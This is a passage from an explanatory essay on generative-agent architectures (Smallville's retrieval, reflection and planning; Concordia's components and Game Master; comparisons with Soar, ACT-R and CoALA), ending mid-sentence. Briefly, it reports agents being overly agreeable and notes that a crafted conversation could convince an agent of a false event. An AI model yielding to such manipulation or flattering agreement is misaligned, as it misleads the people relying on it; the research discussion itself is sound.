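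Recency decays slowly, taking about 138 hours to fall by half. Park and colleagues ran their town for only two days, so no memory's recency could fall much below 0.79. Rescaling stretches this small difference, or an even smaller one, to the full distance between 0 and 1. If the program had last retrieved the three memories 1, 2 and 3 hours ago, their recency would be 0.995, 0.990 and 0.985 before rescaling and 1, about 0.5 and 0 after it. A gap of two hours would then count as much as the difference in importance between tidying a room and asking someone out.

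A memory's score also depends on the other memories in the list. Suppose Maria has a fourth memory, 20 hours old, with an importance of 10 and a similarity of 1. It ranks first, but it also raises the top of the importance and relevance scales, which brings the other memories closer together on both. The memory of discussing the decorations now scores 1.54 and the memory of asking Klaus out scores 1.50, so they change places. If the prompt has room for only two memories, the one about Klaus is now left out, although neither it nor the question has changed.

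It is unclear whether the released code uses the same weights as the paper. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) reports that all three weights are 1 in the code too, and that most retrieval-based memories still use this formula. *Measure Before You Manage* (2026) uses 0.5 for recency, 3 for relevance and 2 for importance, with a decay of 0.99 per step. It describes this as an adaptation for agents that write software, not a replication, so its numbers don't establish what the original program does. The choice of weights matters, because with these values and one step per hour, Maria's three original memories would score about 0.5, 2.9 and 5.0, and recency would hardly affect the ranking.

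The formula also needs a rule for when all memories have the same value, because max − min is then zero. Mesa-LLM's *Source code for mesa_llm.memory.episodic_memory* gives every memory 0.5 in that case. This code is a partial reimplementation for a simulation library, and according to its notes, the rescaling step mirrors the one in the released code.

### Reflection

Retrieval returns records of events, which may not be enough to answer a question about what those events mean. Park and colleagues asked Klaus Mueller, an agent playing a student, to choose one acquaintance to spend an hour with. Using observations alone, Klaus picked Wolfgang, his dormitory neighbour, because he had met him most often, though the two only ever passed each other in the building. Maria would have been a better choice because she shares Klaus's interest in research, but this was not in any single observation.

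A reflection is a general statement that the model infers from stored memories and the program saves as a new memory. The program starts a round of reflection when the importance ratings of an agent's latest observations add up to more than 150. That takes about 75 events with a rating of 2, or 19 with a rating of 8, so an agent reflects more often when more is happening to it. In practice, agents reflected two or three times a day.

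The first call gives the model the 100 most recent memories and asks for the three most salient high-level questions that can be answered from them. For Klaus, these included what topic he is passionate about and what his relationship with Maria is. The program then uses each question as a retrieval query, which can also return memories older than those 100. It numbers the retrieved memories and prompts the model for five insights, each with the numbers of the memories that support it. One insight was that Klaus is dedicated to his research on gentrification, "because of 1, 2, 8, 15". The program stores the insight with links to those four memories.

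Later reflections can build on earlier ones, which produces a tree. Its bottom level contains observations, such as Klaus reading a book on gentrification or talking to a librarian about his project. Statements about his habits and interests are above them, and a statement about the kind of person he is is at the top. The agent chose Maria when these reflections were in its memory stream.

The links record which sentences the model cited, but Park and colleagues describe no step that checks whether an insight follows from those sentences. A mistaken reflection goes into the same list as the observations, and the program can later retrieve it as evidence for another reflection. The program prompts the model only for new insights. A call to check whether an old insight still holds would be easy to add, but this design has none. This is a reason to be cautious about calling the process reflection,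 since people who reflect sometimes conclude that they were wrong.

### Planning

Park and colleagues gave the model Klaus's background and the time of day and asked what he should do now. Each answer was sensible for the time it was given, but the model had him eat lunch at noon, again at half past twelve and again at one. The planning module prevents such repetition by setting the day's activities in advance.

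The first planning prompt contains a summary of the agent and what it did the day before. It ends with a sentence introducing today's plan "in broad strokes", followed by the number 1 and a bracket, so that the model continues with a list. The plan for one agent, Eddy, was to get up at eight, go to classes at ten, work on a composition from one until five, have dinner, finish his assignments and go to bed by eleven. A second call divides a block like the four hours of composing into hours, starting with ideas for the piece. A third divides the hours into steps of 5 to 15 minutes, such as eating a snack or walking around the room. The program makes only the outline in advance and fills in the details shortly before it needs them, because plans tend to change.

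Each step in a plan has a place, a starting time and a duration. The program stores plans in the memory stream too, so retrieval can return what an agent intends to do as well as what has happened to it. Park's lecture shows how similar the modules are at this point. Isabella's agent uses the same few memories about the Valentine's party to produce a plan to decorate the café, an action (going to buy supplies) and a reflection that she enjoys organising events.

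At each time step, the system prompts the language model to decide whether the agent should react to what it has just observed or continue with its plan. Most observations don't require a reaction. For example, a painter who notices her easel can carry on painting.

### John sees Eddy in the garden

Park and colleagues give most of the prompts for one encounter in the Lin household. It begins with Eddy, whose plan calls for a short walk around his workspace. The program has to turn this phrase into a place on the map. It stores the town as a tree, in which the Lins' house contains a garden and the kitchen contains a stove, and each agent has its own copy of the parts it has seen. The program sends the model a list of the areas Eddy knows, with instructions to choose where he should go and to keep him where he is if he can do the activity there. The model chooses the Lins' house, then, in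 further calls, the garden and a spot within it. Ordinary path-finding code moves Eddy there.

John is home early from work and comes within range. The program then takes these steps:

| Step | What goes into it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Store | The sentence that John saw Eddy taking a short walk | A new memory, which a call rates from 1 to 10 |
| Recall | Two queries, one about John's relationship with Eddy and one about what Eddy is doing | A summary: Eddy is John's son, is composing for a class, and likes walking in the garden when he thinks about music |
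| React | The summary of John, the time (4:56 pm), his situation, the observation and the recalled facts | A suggestion that John ask about the composition |
| Plan again | John's existing plan from 4:56 onwards | A new plan that includes the conversation |
| Speak | The text of the React prompt, with the intended question in place of the query about reacting | "Hey Eddy, how's the music composition project for your class coming along?" |

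The React and Speak prompts are nearly identical. The first ends with the question of whether John should react and how, and the second with the question of what he would say. John's apparent interest in his son depends largely on the recall step, which retrieves the fact that Eddy walks when he is thinking about music and so connects his walk in the garden to his homework. If retrieval had missed that fact, John might well have gone indoors.

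Eddy's agent treats John's approach as a new event. It stores the event in the same way and recalls that John is his father, is caring and takes an interest in his studies. In another call, the model generates Eddy's reply, which is that it is going well and that walks around the garden help him clear his head. The text that Park and colleagues print for this call mentions a short walk but no garden. The garden came either from the summary of Eddy, which they don't reproduce there, or from the model itself. The two agents take turns speaking until one of them ends the conversation.

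The program needed about half a dozen calls to the language model to get John to say one sentence. Other calls run in the background. One turns each action into emojis that appear above the character's head, and another works out how an action affects an object. If Isabella is making espresso, the model's output changes the coffee machine from "off" to "brewing coffee". Simulating two days in the life of 25 agents took several real days and cost thousands of dollars.

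### What came from Soar and ACT-R

Park and colleagues present their agents as successors to those built with cognitive architectures such as Soar, which controlled an opponent in the shooting game Quake and pilots in simulated air combat. Like those earlier agents, generative agents have a long-term memory and run in a cycle of perceiving, planning and acting. But they store memories as English sentences instead of symbolic structures, and calls to a language model replace the procedures that programmers wrote by hand.

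The second replacement matters more to Park and colleagues. They considered the older agents robust for their time but limited to what their procedures covered, so developers mostly used them in narrow settings such as shooting games. In Stanford HAI's *Computational Agents Exhibit Believable Humanlike Behavior*, Park said researchers had given up on believable, humanlike agents about ten years earlier because the problem was too difficult. A language model has learned from its training data what people do when their breakfast is burning, so nobody has to write a rule for that situation.

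This makes an agent's actions harder to explain. A researcher who wants to know why a Soar agent did something can look for the rules that proposed and selected the action. In Smallville the researcher can read the prompt, but the step from prompt to action happens inside the network. The program still has some of the control structure that Newell wanted, because code determines when to store, retrieve, reflect and plan, but the model determines nearly everything else.

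### Errors of memory

People who compared interviews with the agents found the full design more believable than versions without some of its modules. Park and colleagues also looked for mistakes, which was easier than it would be with people because the memory stream keeps every sentence. They could check whether an agent had ever received the information it should have used.

Agents sometimes failed to retrieve information that was in their memory. Rajiv Patel, a painter, had heard that Sam Moore was a candidate in the local election, but when asked about the election he said he hadn't been following it too closely. The record of Sam's candidacy was still in Rajiv's memory stream. It had presumably ranked too low for that question, and a different wording might have retrieved it.

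In another case, the program retrieved Tom Moreno's plan to talk to Isabella at her Valentine's party but not his memory of hearing about the party. When someone asked him about it, he wasn't sure there was one, but he remembered that he had to discuss the election with her there, "if one is happening!" A person could hardly remember the plan without remembering the party, because the plan makes no sense unless there is one. But the stream stores the two memories as separate sentences, and the formula scores each separately, so retrieving one doesn't ensure that the other is retrieved too.

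The agents also added details. Isabella knew that Sam was running for mayor, but she also said that he would make an announcement the next day, which they had never discussed. Yuriko Yamamoto described her neighbour Adam Smith as an economist who had written *Wealth of Nations*. This error came from the model's weights, which associate the name with the eighteenth-century author. Better retrieval might not have prevented it, since the model can draw on its general knowledge whatever the prompt contains.

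The agents rarely made things up entirely. When Park and colleagues asked them which other agents they knew, 6 of 453 answers were false. The researchers also traced how news spread. At the start, only Sam knew about his candidacy and only Isabella knew about her party. After two days, 8 agents knew about the candidacy and 13 about the party, and the researchers found the conversation in which each had learned of it. This is reasonable evidence that the memory module can carry information between days and between agents.

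Using the information was harder for the agents. Of the twelve Isabella invited, five came to the party. Three others gave reasons for not coming, such as Rajiv's upcoming exhibition. The remaining four said they were interested but had not planned to go. This may be partly because the prompt for a day's outline contains summaries of the agent and of the previous day, and an invitation missing from both can easily be left out of the plan.

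More memories could also make behaviour worse. Many agents at first had lunch at the café, but after learning about a bar, some began going there at midday, although the designers had meant it for evenings. Agents also made mistakes when facts had not been written down. They walked into an occupied bathroom in the college dormitory, apparently because dormitory bathrooms usually have room for several people, and they entered shops that had closed at five. Park and colleagues suggest adding such facts to the descriptions of the places, such as calling the bathroom a "one-person bathroom". They also warn that someone could use a carefully designed conversation to convince an agent of an event that never happened.

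The last problem affected personality as well as memory. The agents were too polite and agreed too readily, probably because the model's developer had trained it to be helpful. Mei greeted her husband formally and ended their conversation by telling him that it had been good to talk to him. Other agents suggested that Isabella include a Shakespeare reading or a professional networking event in her party. Neither fitted her character, but she rarely refused, and after a while she said that she was very interested in literature. The program rebuilds its summary of each agent from retrieved memories, so this new interest could later appear among Isabella's core characteristics.

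## Concordia: agents assembled from interchangeable components

Concordia, a Python library that Vezhnevets and colleagues at Google DeepMind released in 2023, gives agents a memory stream like Smallville's but lets researchers choose the other modules. In Smallville, every agent has the same modules, and a researcher who wanted different ones would have to rewrite the program. The examples released with Concordia include one that approximates Smallville's agents, with parts for identity, planning and reflection, and another in which the agent consists entirely of three questions.

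### Two equations

Concordia's modules are called components. Every component has a name, such as "dietary preferences", and a state, which is a piece of English text such as "Alice is vegetarian". Most also have a procedure for updating that text. A model of an economy might need components for an agent's possessions and finances, and a model of illness might need one for stress.

Let mₜ be the agent's long-term memory at time t, meaning all the sentences stored so far, and let zₜ be the states of its n components, z¹ₜ to zⁿₜ. Vezhnevets and colleagues call zₜ the agent's working memory. The agent's action is a draw

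aₜ ~ p(· | fᵃ(zₜ)).

In words, code joins the states of the components into one prompt, adds a question such as what Alice would do in the next hour, and takes the language model's continuation as the action. The function fᵃ does the joining, and in its simplest form it just puts the states one after another. Component i gets its next state from a second draw,

zⁱₜ₊₁ ~ p(· | fⁱ(zₜ, mₜ)).

To update a component in Concordia, code builds a prompt from the components' current states and sentences from long-term memory. The language model's continuation of this prompt becomes the component's new state. For example, when a new observation makes the current plan impossible, the plan component can revise it, taking into account the current state of the goal component.

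Only the second formula contains mₜ, so what Alice has stored about Bob can affect her actions only if some component first puts it into words. The same is true of what she sees, because observations go into the memory as soon as they arrive.

Otherwise the two formulas describe the same operation and differ only in where the text goes. Code sends an action to the simulated world and keeps a component's state inside the agent. Vezhnevets and colleagues therefore suggest treating each component as a small agent, and the whole agent as one more component. They compare the components to a "society of mind", AI researcher Marvin Minsky's name for his theory that a mind consists of many small processes. In Minsky's theory, each process is too simple to think, and intelligence comes from how the processes work together. A Concordia component that calls the language model, however, can draw on all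 of the model's knowledge.

The hunger component that Vezhnevets and colleagues propose, which never calls the model, could be as short as this invented version:

```
hours = time now - time of last meal
if hours < 3:     state = "Alice is not hungry."
else if hours < 6: state = "Alice is hungry."
else:             state = "Alice is very hungry."
```

This component always gives the same output for the same input, and a researcher can change 6 hours to 8 and know exactly what is different. How "very hungry" affects Alice's behaviour still depends on the language model, which receives it as one more sentence in the prompt.

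### An agent made of three questions

Olsen and March argue in *The logic of appropriateness* that people follow rules that fit their role and situation because they regard those rules as natural and legitimate. March called the three questions behind this recognition (what kind of situation is this?), identity (what kind of person am I?) and rules (what does a person such as I do here?). According to Managing Research Library's *decision making as rule following*, neither preferences nor expected consequences enter directly into such a decision.

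The 2023 release of Concordia included agents whose only components were these three questions. The agents play four friends snowed in at a pub, two of whom are arguing about a crashed car. The library's current page, Google DeepMind's *Concordia*, still uses the scene as its introductory example.

*Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) gives the prompts for an agent of this type and its answers. The agent, Rory, has just spent a long time turning pegs on a board and has accepted $200 to tell the next participant that the task was enjoyable.

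| Question | What the prompt contains | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| What kind of person is Rory? | His 25 most recent memories and a request to infer three things from how he has acted | He follows instructions, perseveres with tedious tasks and would take money to lie about his opinion |
| What kind of situation is this? | All his memories and the time | He has agreed to the favour and is now alone with the next participant |
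| What would a person like Rory do? | Both answers and the 25 memories | He would call the task enjoyable and interesting |
| What will Rory say? | Role-playing instructions and all three questions with their answers | "That task wasn't so bad, you know?" |

The third component's output had already determined what Rory would do, and the last call only put that decision into words. The formulas allow this because they don't specify how much of a decision is made in the components before the action. To find out why Rory lied, a researcher should therefore look at the third prompt as well as the last one.

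The program also stores the answers about Rory's character and intentions in his memory. If he does something similar in the next scene, the earlier description of him as someone who would lie for money may be among the evidence.

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) points out that people usually act appropriately without deliberating, as when they lower their voices on going indoors. Rory's program works through all the questions at every step, even when he is only drinking tea. Leaving routine behaviour to the model's weights and using the questions only in unfamiliar situations would be quicker, but someone would then have to decide which situations are unfamiliar.

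Giving a Concordia agent new questions can change the theory of decision-making it follows. Leibo and colleagues describe an agent that answers three new ones: what its options are, what the consequences of each would be, and which has the highest expected value. This is roughly how economists have traditionally modelled people.

### The Game Master

In Concordia, an agent's action is only an attempt, and a Game Master determines what happens. If Alice's agent produces "Alice eats the apple", the Game Master has to establish whether the apple is still there. It is named after the person who runs a tabletop role-playing game such as Dungeons & Dragons. Like an agent, the Game Master has its own memory and components, but its components describe the world. It repeatedly works out the state of the world, what event results from an agent's attempt, what each agent observes of the event, and how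 the event affects any quantities the experimenter is tracking.

The event is another draw from the language model,

eₜ ~ p(· | fᵉ(zₜ), aₜ),

where zₜ now stands for the states of the Game Master's components and aₜ is what the agent tried to do. After updating those components, the Game Master generates an observation for each player who would have noticed the event. Bob, who is upstairs, gets none. He finds out that the apple has gone when he comes down.

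A language model simulating the world on its own might let Alice spend the same £10 twice, so experimenters can use code to track certain quantities, which Vezhnevets and colleagues call grounded variables. If money is one of them, the Game Master can reject a purchase that costs more than Alice has. Other components control what each player knows. For example, a location component stores everyone's location but shows each player only their own.

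A Game Master can also hand control to another for part of the simulation. In a simulated fishing village, for example, the main Game Master might advance the clock an hour at a time, while a second runs each fishing trip in finer detail and passes the resulting memories back. The 2023 examples handle conversations the same way.

All this gives the Game Master a lot of influence over the results. *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (2026) tests whether corruption develops among agents representing government institutions, such as a treasury and a parliament. The researchers kept the Game Master strictly reactive. It introduced no corruption-related events, and its prompt stated no preferred outcome. It intervened only to stop one agent from forcing another to act without consent. If the Game Master had been written to produce a good story, a scandal would have been weak evidence about the agents'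 own behavior.

### Ajzen's theory as a series of prompts

Vezhnevets and colleagues note that many psychological theories take an "arrow and box" approach, and that the deliberative processes these theories describe "are also easy to capture in computational models" with agents like these. Their main example is the theory of planned behaviour, which the psychologist Icek Ajzen reviewed in 1991 in *The Theory of Planned Behavior*. In this theory, three things determine whether a person intends to do something: their attitude towards doing it, whether they think other people would approve (the subjective norm), and how much control they think they have over doing it. The intention then leads to the behaviour.

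Vezhnevets and colleagues describe the components for such an agent without reporting any results from it. The first generates possible behaviours. With Alice as the agent, its prompt might be:

```
Alice is in her kitchen. On the table are an apple and a banana.
She has had nothing since breakfast, and she prefers apples.
Bob asked her to leave the apple for him.
The village shop closes in ten minutes.
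Question: What could Alice do now? List three options.
Answer:
```

Suppose the model lists eating the apple, eating the banana, and eating the apple and then buying Bob another. For each option, the program sends the scene to the model three more times, with a different question at the end. These are the questions for the last option, adapted from the paper's wording:

```
Attitude: Does Alice feel good or bad about eating the apple and
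          buying Bob another?
Norm:     Does Alice think most people would approve or disapprove
          of eating the apple and buying Bob another?
Control:  How easy or hard would it be for Alice to eat the apple and
          buy Bob another now, and how likely is she to succeed?
```

Code then joins the nine answers into a plan, which serves as the intention, and puts it into the prompt for the action:

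```
Alice is in her kitchen. On the table are an apple and a banana.
Alice's plan:
- Eat the apple. She would enjoy it. Most people would disapprove.
  It would be easy.
- Eat the banana. She would not mind it. Most people would approve.
  It would be easy.
- Eat the apple and buy Bob another. She likes the idea. Most people
  would approve. She would probably find the shop closed.
Question: What does Alice do next?
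Answer: Alice
```

After eleven calls, the likely continuation is "eats the banana", because each answer has ruled out other actions. Without the norm component, Alice would probably eat the apple, and without the control component, she might eat it and set off for the shop.

The result is still recognisable as Ajzen's diagram, but several details have changed. The program's "plan" is a list of considerations, and Alice has no intention until the final call chooses between them. Psychologists measure intentions separately from behaviour to test how well one predicts the other. Ajzen reported that attitudes, norms and perceived control predict intentions with high accuracy, and that intentions and perceived control explain a considerable part of people's later behaviour. To test the same relationships in Alice, a researcher would have to add a component that prompts the language model for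 her intention.

The theory also gives perceived control two arrows. According to Newcastle University's *Theory of Planned Behaviour*, control helped determine both the intention and the behaviour in earlier versions, while in later ones it changes how strongly the intention affects the behaviour. In Alice's final prompt, the sentence about the shop is one of several, and nothing constrains how the model uses it. Code could represent a separate arrow, for example by leaving out of the action prompt any option that Alice considers nearly impossible.

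The wording of the question that Vezhnevets and colleagues propose is also a problem, because it covers both how easy the behaviour would be and how likely it would be to succeed. Ajzen later specified that he meant control over performing the behaviour, not over its outcome. Alice can easily walk to the shop, for example, but she can't make it stay open. A model will rate her control as high if it answers the first half of the question and low if it answers the second.

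Newell complained that the flow diagrams of his day couldn't carry out the tasks they described. A diagram built in Concordia can, because the language model supplies whatever the psychologist left out. This is convenient, but it makes gaps in a theory easier to miss, because they no longer stop the program from running. Coltheart's group had to specify how fast each of the two reading routes worked before their program could read a word, whereas Ajzen's model runs in Concordia without anyone specifying how much weight an attitude has relative to a norm.

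### Entities and engines

In 2025, Vezhnevets and colleagues described a second version of the library, based on the entity-component pattern used in video-game software. In this pattern, a character is an entity, which is little more than a name and a container for the components that provide all its abilities. Programmers often instead define each new kind of character as a variation on an existing kind, which can produce long chains of variations that break easily. In Concordia, the Game Master is also an entity, and researchers can create entities for companies or courts, with components for their accounts or proceedings.

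An engine runs the simulation by calling two functions on each entity, "observe" and "act". When it calls "act", the entity's context components contribute text, and an acting component combines these texts and returns an action. The context components can then respond to what the entity did. An entity can have many context components but only one acting component. This lets an experimenter change how an agent decides without changing its sources of information.

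Concordia also offers several engines, so traders in a simulated market can all place their orders at once, while people in a conversation take turns and users of a social network can post at any time.

The pattern is meant to let engineers and designers work separately. An engineer writes a component, such as one for social norms, with a few adjustable settings. A designer can then combine existing components to build, for example, an agent with a poor memory and a strong sense of obligation, or start from a ready-made set called a prefab. The current version, 2.4.0, has the same structure and includes components contributed by users. It still takes a lot of code to use, with even the standard examples of two to four agents taking 1,100 to 1,300 lines of Python, according to United Nations University. The university has developed a web form that replaces this code and announced its free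 release in *The Concordia Simulation Builder Is Now Open Source* (2026).

### What an experimenter can learn by swapping components

If two agents differ in only one component and live through the same events, the experimenter can attribute a consistent difference in their behaviour to that component. Matyas and colleagues used this method to compare three theories of why people change their attitudes. Leon Festinger thought people feel discomfort when their thoughts and actions conflict, and change one or the other to relieve it. Elliot Aronson thought this happens only when the conflict threatens their view of themselves as moral or competent. Daryl Bem thought people work out their attitudes by observing their own behaviour, with no need for discomfort.

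The Festinger and Aronson agents have the same components for the situation, attitudes and beliefs, but differ in the component that looks for conflicts. The Bem agent uses the three questions that Rory answered. Bem had not specified how people draw conclusions from their behaviour, so the researchers had to choose a procedure. They repeatedly adjusted all three agents until they reproduced the main effects of the classic experiments, so the comparison could not show which theory is right.

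Experimenters can also keep the agent the same and change everything around it. In the 2024 Concordia Contest, each entrant submitted a set of components, and the organisers tested it in various scenarios with different characters, so an agent tailored to a single character's life story would have done badly. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) reports that 25 teams submitted a final agent.

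Components also make errors easier to diagnose, because the program can save their states at every step. Suppose Alice eats the apple that she promised to Bob. If the promise was in the action prompt, Vezhnevets and colleagues would blame the language model. If it wasn't, they would blame the components. The record shows which call went wrong, but not what happened inside the network during it.

### Choices that the diagram leaves out

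A diagram of a Concordia agent shows the components and the arrows between them. It usually doesn't show the order in which they run. In the formula for updating a component, every component reads the states from time t, so all of them work from equally old information. If they run one after another instead, component i can read the new states of those before it:

zⁱₜ₊₁ ~ p(· | fⁱ(z¹ₜ₊₁, …, zⁱ⁻¹ₜ₊₁, zⁱₜ, …, zⁿₜ, mₜ)).

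Suppose Alice is alone in the kitchen and Bob walks in. One component describes her situation and another makes her plans. If the situation component runs first, the plan can take Bob into account. If both run at the same time, the plan is still based on the old description, in which Alice is alone, and she may reach for the apple in front of him. The 2023 version of Concordia ran updates at the same time to avoid waiting for each call, and did not guarantee which would finish first. Researchers who needed a particular order had to use a special wrapper. Leibo and colleagues later made the order part of their formal description, in which the model predicts each piece of text from all the pieces before it and the action comes last.

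The order of the text in the action prompt is another choice. In the 2023 version, it is the order in which the researcher listed the components. A language model may give a different answer when the same sentences appear in a different order, so moving one line of code could change what an agent does without changing the diagram.

How often a component updates can matter even more. Vezhnevets and colleagues recommend updating some components less often, to reduce calls to the language model or to make the agent more consistent over time. If the description of Alice's character changes only once a week, her personality will seem stable, but that stability will come from the researcher's update schedule.

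At the other extreme, the program of Matyas and colleagues gives each agent a random personality profile, uses it to write memories of childhood and youth, and then discards the profile. Rory's description of himself comes from his 25 most recent memories. Another agent, Sandra, accumulated 39 memories in her first 24 minutes at the laboratory. At that rate, Rory's childhood would soon drop out of the prompt about what kind of person he is. The prompt about his situation contains all his memories but includes an instruction to leave out personality traits. From then on, his original personality could influence him only through what he had recently done or concluded about himself. That fits Bem's theory, but it would be a strange way to model a lasting character.

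A component's wording can build in the expected result. The Festinger agent's prompt includes an instruction not to count a conflict if a significant external reward explains the behaviour, and a later prompt adds that people tend to rationalise what they have done. Both statements are part of the theory, so including them is reasonable, but they mean the agent is partly following instructions when it changes its attitude after a small payment and not after a large one.

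Even the setting can affect how agents behave. The agents originally waited for their appointment in a library, which the researchers had chosen as a neutral place, but the library led many of them to act like academics and criticise the ethics of the experiment. The researchers solved this by letting the model choose a suitable starting place for each character.

In 2023, Vezhnevets and colleagues recommended repeating simulations with different details and different ways of asking the same question, to check that supposedly irrelevant choices don't affect the results. They also advised researchers to make as few modelling choices as possible and to keep them general. Three years later, Matyas and colleagues wrote that their agents still needed further checks, including systematically rewording the prompts and removing individual reasoning steps.

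## Theory: how closely prompted modules match psychological ones

Researchers disagree about what the resemblance between agent diagrams and psychological ones means. Some treat a prompted agent as a model of the mind, which could be right or wrong about how people think. Others treat psychology as a source of designs for useful software, whether or not the software works internally as a mind does. Sceptics think engineers have borrowed little besides the names. The right view may also differ from one module to another.

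### Agents as models of the mind

Vezhnevets and colleagues call agents such as their own and Smallville's "biologically plausible descriptions of the brain, at some level of analysis". They offer this as one of several ways to interpret Concordia, and people can use it without accepting that interpretation. On their account, a network in the brain repeatedly predicts the next symbol, starting from the contents of working memory, and the resulting string becomes speech or action. Symbols reach working memory from the current stimulus or from long-term memory, and the rest of the agent serves to supply the predictor with the right sentences.

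Some of their evidence comes from recordings of brain activity during conversation. Features that a language model computes from the preceding words can account for brain activity shared by speaker and listener. The same representations appear in the speaker's brain before a word is spoken and in the listener's brain afterward.

Other evidence comes from behaviour. People can start a sentence without knowing how they will finish it, so perhaps the brain, like a language model, continues whatever pattern it has begun. Vezhnevets and colleagues find more concrete support in split-brain patients, whose surgeons cut the connection between the two halves of the brain to treat epilepsy. An experimenter can show an instruction to the right half alone, and the patient carries it out with the left hand. When asked why, the patient answers with the left half, which handles speech but never received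 the instruction. Patients make up a reason that fits what the left half did receive, and they usually sound confident.

The model generates an agent's account of its own action in a similar way. If a researcher asks Rory, the Concordia agent who lied for $200, why he did it, the model continues a text that contains his memories and the question. This new call has no access to the computation that produced the lie.

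Vezhnevets and colleagues also distinguish two ways an agent can follow a rule. It can store the rule as a sentence, which takes up room in working memory and may be hard to retrieve later. Or the rule can be implicit in the weights, so that the agent follows it without being able to state it. They compare the second way to US Supreme Court justice Potter Stewart, who couldn't define obscenity but said he knew it when he saw it.

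This evidence supports the predictor more than the modules around it. The recordings concern how the brain processes language, and they would look the same whether people had one planner, five or none. Split-brain patients show that people can sincerely misreport their reasons, but this is compatible with most theories of the mind. The phrase "at some level of analysis" doesn't specify which features of an agent have counterparts in the brain, and researchers have to specify them before an experiment can contradict the claim.

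### Agents built from psychological designs

Sumers and colleagues start from production systems, the sets of rules that Newell recommended. The mathematician Emil Post introduced them in the 1940s as rules for rewriting strings of symbols. For example, the rule XYZ → XWZ replaces Y with W wherever Y stands between X and Z. Newell and Herbert Simon later let a rule's conditions refer to the world. In one of their examples, a thermostat turns on the furnace if the temperature is below 70°F and the furnace is off.

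A language model also turns one string into another. If X is the prompt and Y a continuation, a call carries out the production X → XY, and the weights determine how likely each possible Y is. Sumers and colleagues therefore describe the model as a probabilistic production system, and methods of prompting as sequences of productions. For example, a program can have the model answer a question Q, criticise the answer A and then use the criticism C to answer again:

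Q → QA → QAC → QACA

Researchers built architectures such as Soar to control production systems, and Sumers and colleagues propose to control language models in the same way. Their scheme, CoALA, sorts an agent's memory into four kinds that Soar also has:

| Memory | In Soar | In a language agent, according to CoALA | In Smallville |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | The current situation and goals | Variables that the program keeps from one call to the next | The time, John's situation and the facts recalled about Eddy |
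| Episodic | Past states of working memory | Records of earlier experience | Observations |
| Semantic | Facts | Knowledge about the world and the agent itself | Reflections |
| Procedural | Rules | The model's weights and the program's code | gpt-3.5-turbo and the code around it |

Agent memories don't sort cleanly into the psychological types. A model's weights are classed as procedural memory, which normally means skills, but they also contain facts that a psychologist would call semantic, such as that Adam Smith wrote *Wealth of Nations*. Smallville keeps observations and reflections in one list and retrieves both with one formula, whereas Soar has separate stores with different rules. Laird explains that a Soar episode is a snapshot of everything in working memory at one moment, and that the agent can step from it to the next one. With such a memory, the Smallville agent Tom Moreno might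 have recalled Isabella's party along with his plan to talk to her there.

CoALA's decision cycle also resembles Soar's. An agent proposes actions, evaluates them, selects one and carries it out. Sumers and colleagues classify Smallville's agents as only proposing actions. The model generates a reaction, and the program uses it without comparing it to any other.

A call also differs from a rule in that a language model continues any text, even when it lacks the relevant knowledge, whereas a Soar agent would reach an impasse. Yuriko had no memory of her neighbour writing a book, but the call still returned text saying that the neighbour had written one.

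Liu, Arumugam and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents*, object that CoALA doesn't specify how to build an agent and makes no concrete connection to particular cognitive models. They propose agent templates to fill this gap. They define a module as a function that takes a text of up to some maximum length and returns a probability distribution over such texts, from which the program draws one. Both language models and tools such as search engines fit this definition.

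An agent template is a directed acyclic graph, G = (V, E), where V is a set of modules and E is a set of one-way connections that form no loops. Each module runs after all the modules that feed it have finished. For Alice, V could contain Retrieve, Appraise and Decide, with E containing Retrieve → Appraise, Retrieve → Decide and Appraise → Decide. Since the graph has no loops, anything she learns must be output and then fed back as input on the next run. Broadbent's diagram has a loop, the rehearsal arrow, which a template can imitate only by running repeatedly.

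One agent in their survey advises users on what to say in a difficult conversation. It draws on a theory that speakers choose their words by imagining how listeners will react. Separate calls to the language model produce general advice, candidate messages and profiles of the likely audience, and then simulate the audience's reaction to each message. Human judges rated the results higher than those of simpler versions.

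Liu and colleagues also argue against looking for a single best design, citing the no-free-lunch theorem, according to which no method is better than all others on every possible problem. But most possible problems look nothing like the tasks people give to agents, so one design could still be best for those tasks.

Liu and colleagues recommend trying the old designs first, partly to find out where they fail. They see no sign yet that language models need entirely new designs, though some people think they do because the models are so new. Others would let language models search for designs automatically. Liu and colleagues think that cognitive models would give such a search a good starting point and make the results easier to interpret. They also expect an unguided search to end up with designs that resemble existing ones. But they acknowledge that recent reasoning models can often divide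 a problem into parts by themselves, whereas earlier designs used a separate module to do this.

None of this requires an agent to think as people do. Another agent in the survey has six modules based on ideas about the prefrontal cortex, a part of the brain involved in planning. It would solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle just as well if those ideas were wrong.

### The case that only the names are the same

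In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about AI researchers who gave parts of their programs names such as UNDERSTAND and GOAL. He called these names wishful mnemonics, because researchers who use them assume what they ought to demonstrate. He suggested calling the UNDERSTAND procedure G0034 instead and then trying to convince people that G0034 understood something.

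Smallville's reflection module does less than its name suggests. It requests five generalisations from a numbered list and stores them. Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026), in *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, argue that agents usually lack a layer that monitors the whole run, estimates what the agent doesn't know and changes its strategy in response. People do this when they notice that they aren't making progress. Smallville's module produces statements about Klaus's research and his friends, but doesn't check whether his current plan is working.

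Upreti and colleagues also distinguish having a component from using it well. An agent can have a good memory store and still fail to notice that a new fact contradicts an old one. Liu and colleagues describe cognitive models as hypotheses that take the same inputs as people and produce the same outputs, including choices and reaction times. Researchers then test these hypotheses against human data. By that standard, a module with a psychological name is not a cognitive model until someone has tested it that way.

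Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *A Case for AI Consciousness*, think the sentences in a language agent count as beliefs or desires because of how the program uses them. Many theories of mind treat human thoughts the same way. The thought "I am eating" can be a belief or a desire, depending on what it does, and as a desire it leads to plans for getting food. On this view, a store that lets past events affect later decisions would be a memory because of what it does, whatever the programmer calls it.

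McDermott's test also works differently on a prompted agent. Renaming a procedure doesn't change what an ordinary program does, but Alice's prompt contains the words "Alice remembers", and the model's continuation depends on them. If the same three sentences appeared under "Alice has heard a rumour", she might well choose differently. The name may have this effect only because the training text is full of people who act on what they remember.

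### Retrieval in Smallville and in ACT-R

Memory retrieval allows the most exact comparison, because both sides have a formula. In ACT-R, the base-level activation of a memory is

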